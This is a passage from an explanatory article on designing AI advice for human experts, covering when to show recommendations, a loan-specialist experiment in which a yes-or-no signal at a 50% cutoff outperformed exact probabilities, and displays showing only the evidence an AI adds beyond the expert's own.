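The method could still be useful to a hospital that measures *V* for its own radiologists. The curve would be a safer guide to which cases to automate than to what to blur or hide. The first decision uses radiologists' accuracy with exact predictions, which the hospital can observe directly. The second requires forecasting how they would respond to messages they have never seen, and overlapping evidence makes those forecasts less reliable.

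Researchers can also use experimental data to estimate directly when to show advice to a professional. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) studied a judge who received recommendations from a pretrial risk assessment. They considered simple rules based on the assessment's scores and estimated that the judge should see the recommendation only when the defendant's risk scores were relatively high and the assessment had flagged a risk of violence.

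### Replacing the probability with a yes or no

Even if people must make every final decision, an organisation can change the form of the advice. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) argue in *Calibrated Coarsening* that people who update badly may do better with less detailed advice.

Suppose a loan officer should approve an applicant whenever the AI puts the chance of repayment above 50%, but distrusts the AI and approves only above 70%. The officer wrongly rejects everyone between 50% and 70%. Now suppose the AI reveals only whether the chance is above 50%, and the average among applicants above 50% is 78%. Because the officer can no longer tell the marginal applicants from the strong ones, the officer treats each of them as a 78% and approves them all, including those who were wrongly rejected before.

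The best cutoff depends on what the officer already thinks. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that, under mild conditions, a designer who knew this could always find a yes-or-no message that works better than the full probability for someone who updates wrongly. Without that knowledge, the designer should use roughly the cutoff that would be right for someone whose only information comes from the AI. This approximation works best if few people switch between following and ignoring the message when the cutoff moves slightly, and if those who follow it are typical of the whole group.

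They tested the idea on 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each specialist judged 50 real past applications, ten in each of five conditions, and earned a bonus for every correct decision.

| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| AI's exact probability | 69.8% |
| Whether it was above 30% | 68.8% |
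| Whether it was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 66.6% |

The 50% cutoff, chosen in advance using the theory, beat the exact probability by 4.0 points (standard error 1.7). The gain was 2.9 points (1.4) after accounting for differences between applications. Specialists also decided about 7% faster. The poor results at 30% and 70% suggest that simplicity alone does not explain the gain.

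However, approving every applicant would have been right 66% of the time, and following the AI 82%. The AI had all the information in the application, and the specialists' own judgement added nothing to its prediction. A lender free to automate would have done far better by letting the AI decide. The yes-or-no message is meant for organisations that can't automate for legal or practical reasons.

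Coarse advice is riskier when people know something the AI doesn't, because they need to know how strong the AI's evidence is before they can weigh it against their own. *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a field study of small-business lending, examines when loan officers add value to AI recommendations. It links their contribution to "soft" information, which is hard to quantify, and finds that conflicts of interest and limited attention reduce that contribution.

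This may be why the fact-checkers did no better with a three-level signal than with exact probabilities. Unlike the loan specialists, they had evidence of their own. They also saw a number every time, whereas the loan specialists saw a "yes" or "no", which may feel more like an instruction. The method based on *V* assumes that wording has no such effect.

The fact-checking data support a yes-or-no message if the goal is to make people follow the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky calculate that the best signal for that purpose splits the AI's probabilities in two at about 52%. Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, gives a different reason for coarse advice. If opening a case for review has a fixed cost, people mainly need to know when a review is worthwhile, and finer distinctions add little.

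Tailoring the cutoff to each person might help further. From the same data, Dreyfuss and Hoong predict a gain of 2.5 points from choosing among the three cutoffs for each specialist. But each specialist made only ten decisions per condition, so the estimates are noisy, and choosing the best of them tends to exaggerate the gain. For the fact-checkers, the predicted gain from tailoring policies to groups that differed in skill, effort or confidence was at most about half a point. In *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) registered an experiment with 200 to 300 loan specialists to test personal cutoffs against a common one.

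Exaggerating the AI's probabilities could offset people's tendency to underuse them, but it may backfire if people notice. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky consider an AI that shows 100% whenever its real probability is at least 75%, and 0% whenever it is 32% or less. If people never noticed, their predicted accuracy would rise from 73.5% with the real probabilities to 74.7%. Once they learned what the displayed numbers meant, it would fall to 73.3%, because the exaggeration removes information.

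### Showing only what the AI adds

None of these formats removes evidence that the expert has already used. Software would have to collect the expert's probability first, then show the correct update term or the combined probability instead of the AI's probability. In the earlier example, where the radiologist's probability is 27% and the AI responds to a patch the radiologist has already seen, the display would show that the AI adds no new evidence.

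In the fact-checking experiment, the statistical model that combined both sources was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for people who saw the AI's exact probability. If people had followed such a display perfectly, they could have matched the model's accuracy. That would be a gain of about 2 percentage points where people must decide every case, but only 0.4 points over the policy that automates the confident cases. The potential gain is probably larger for radiologists, who lost more of the benefit the AI could have provided.

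Balakrishnan and colleagues tested an approach with a similar aim, in which people adjust the algorithm's prediction only for information it lacks. People don't have to report a probability first, but they must know what information the algorithm has already used. That is easy with a shop promotion missing from the data, but much harder with a faint shadow on an X-ray that the AI may already have detected.
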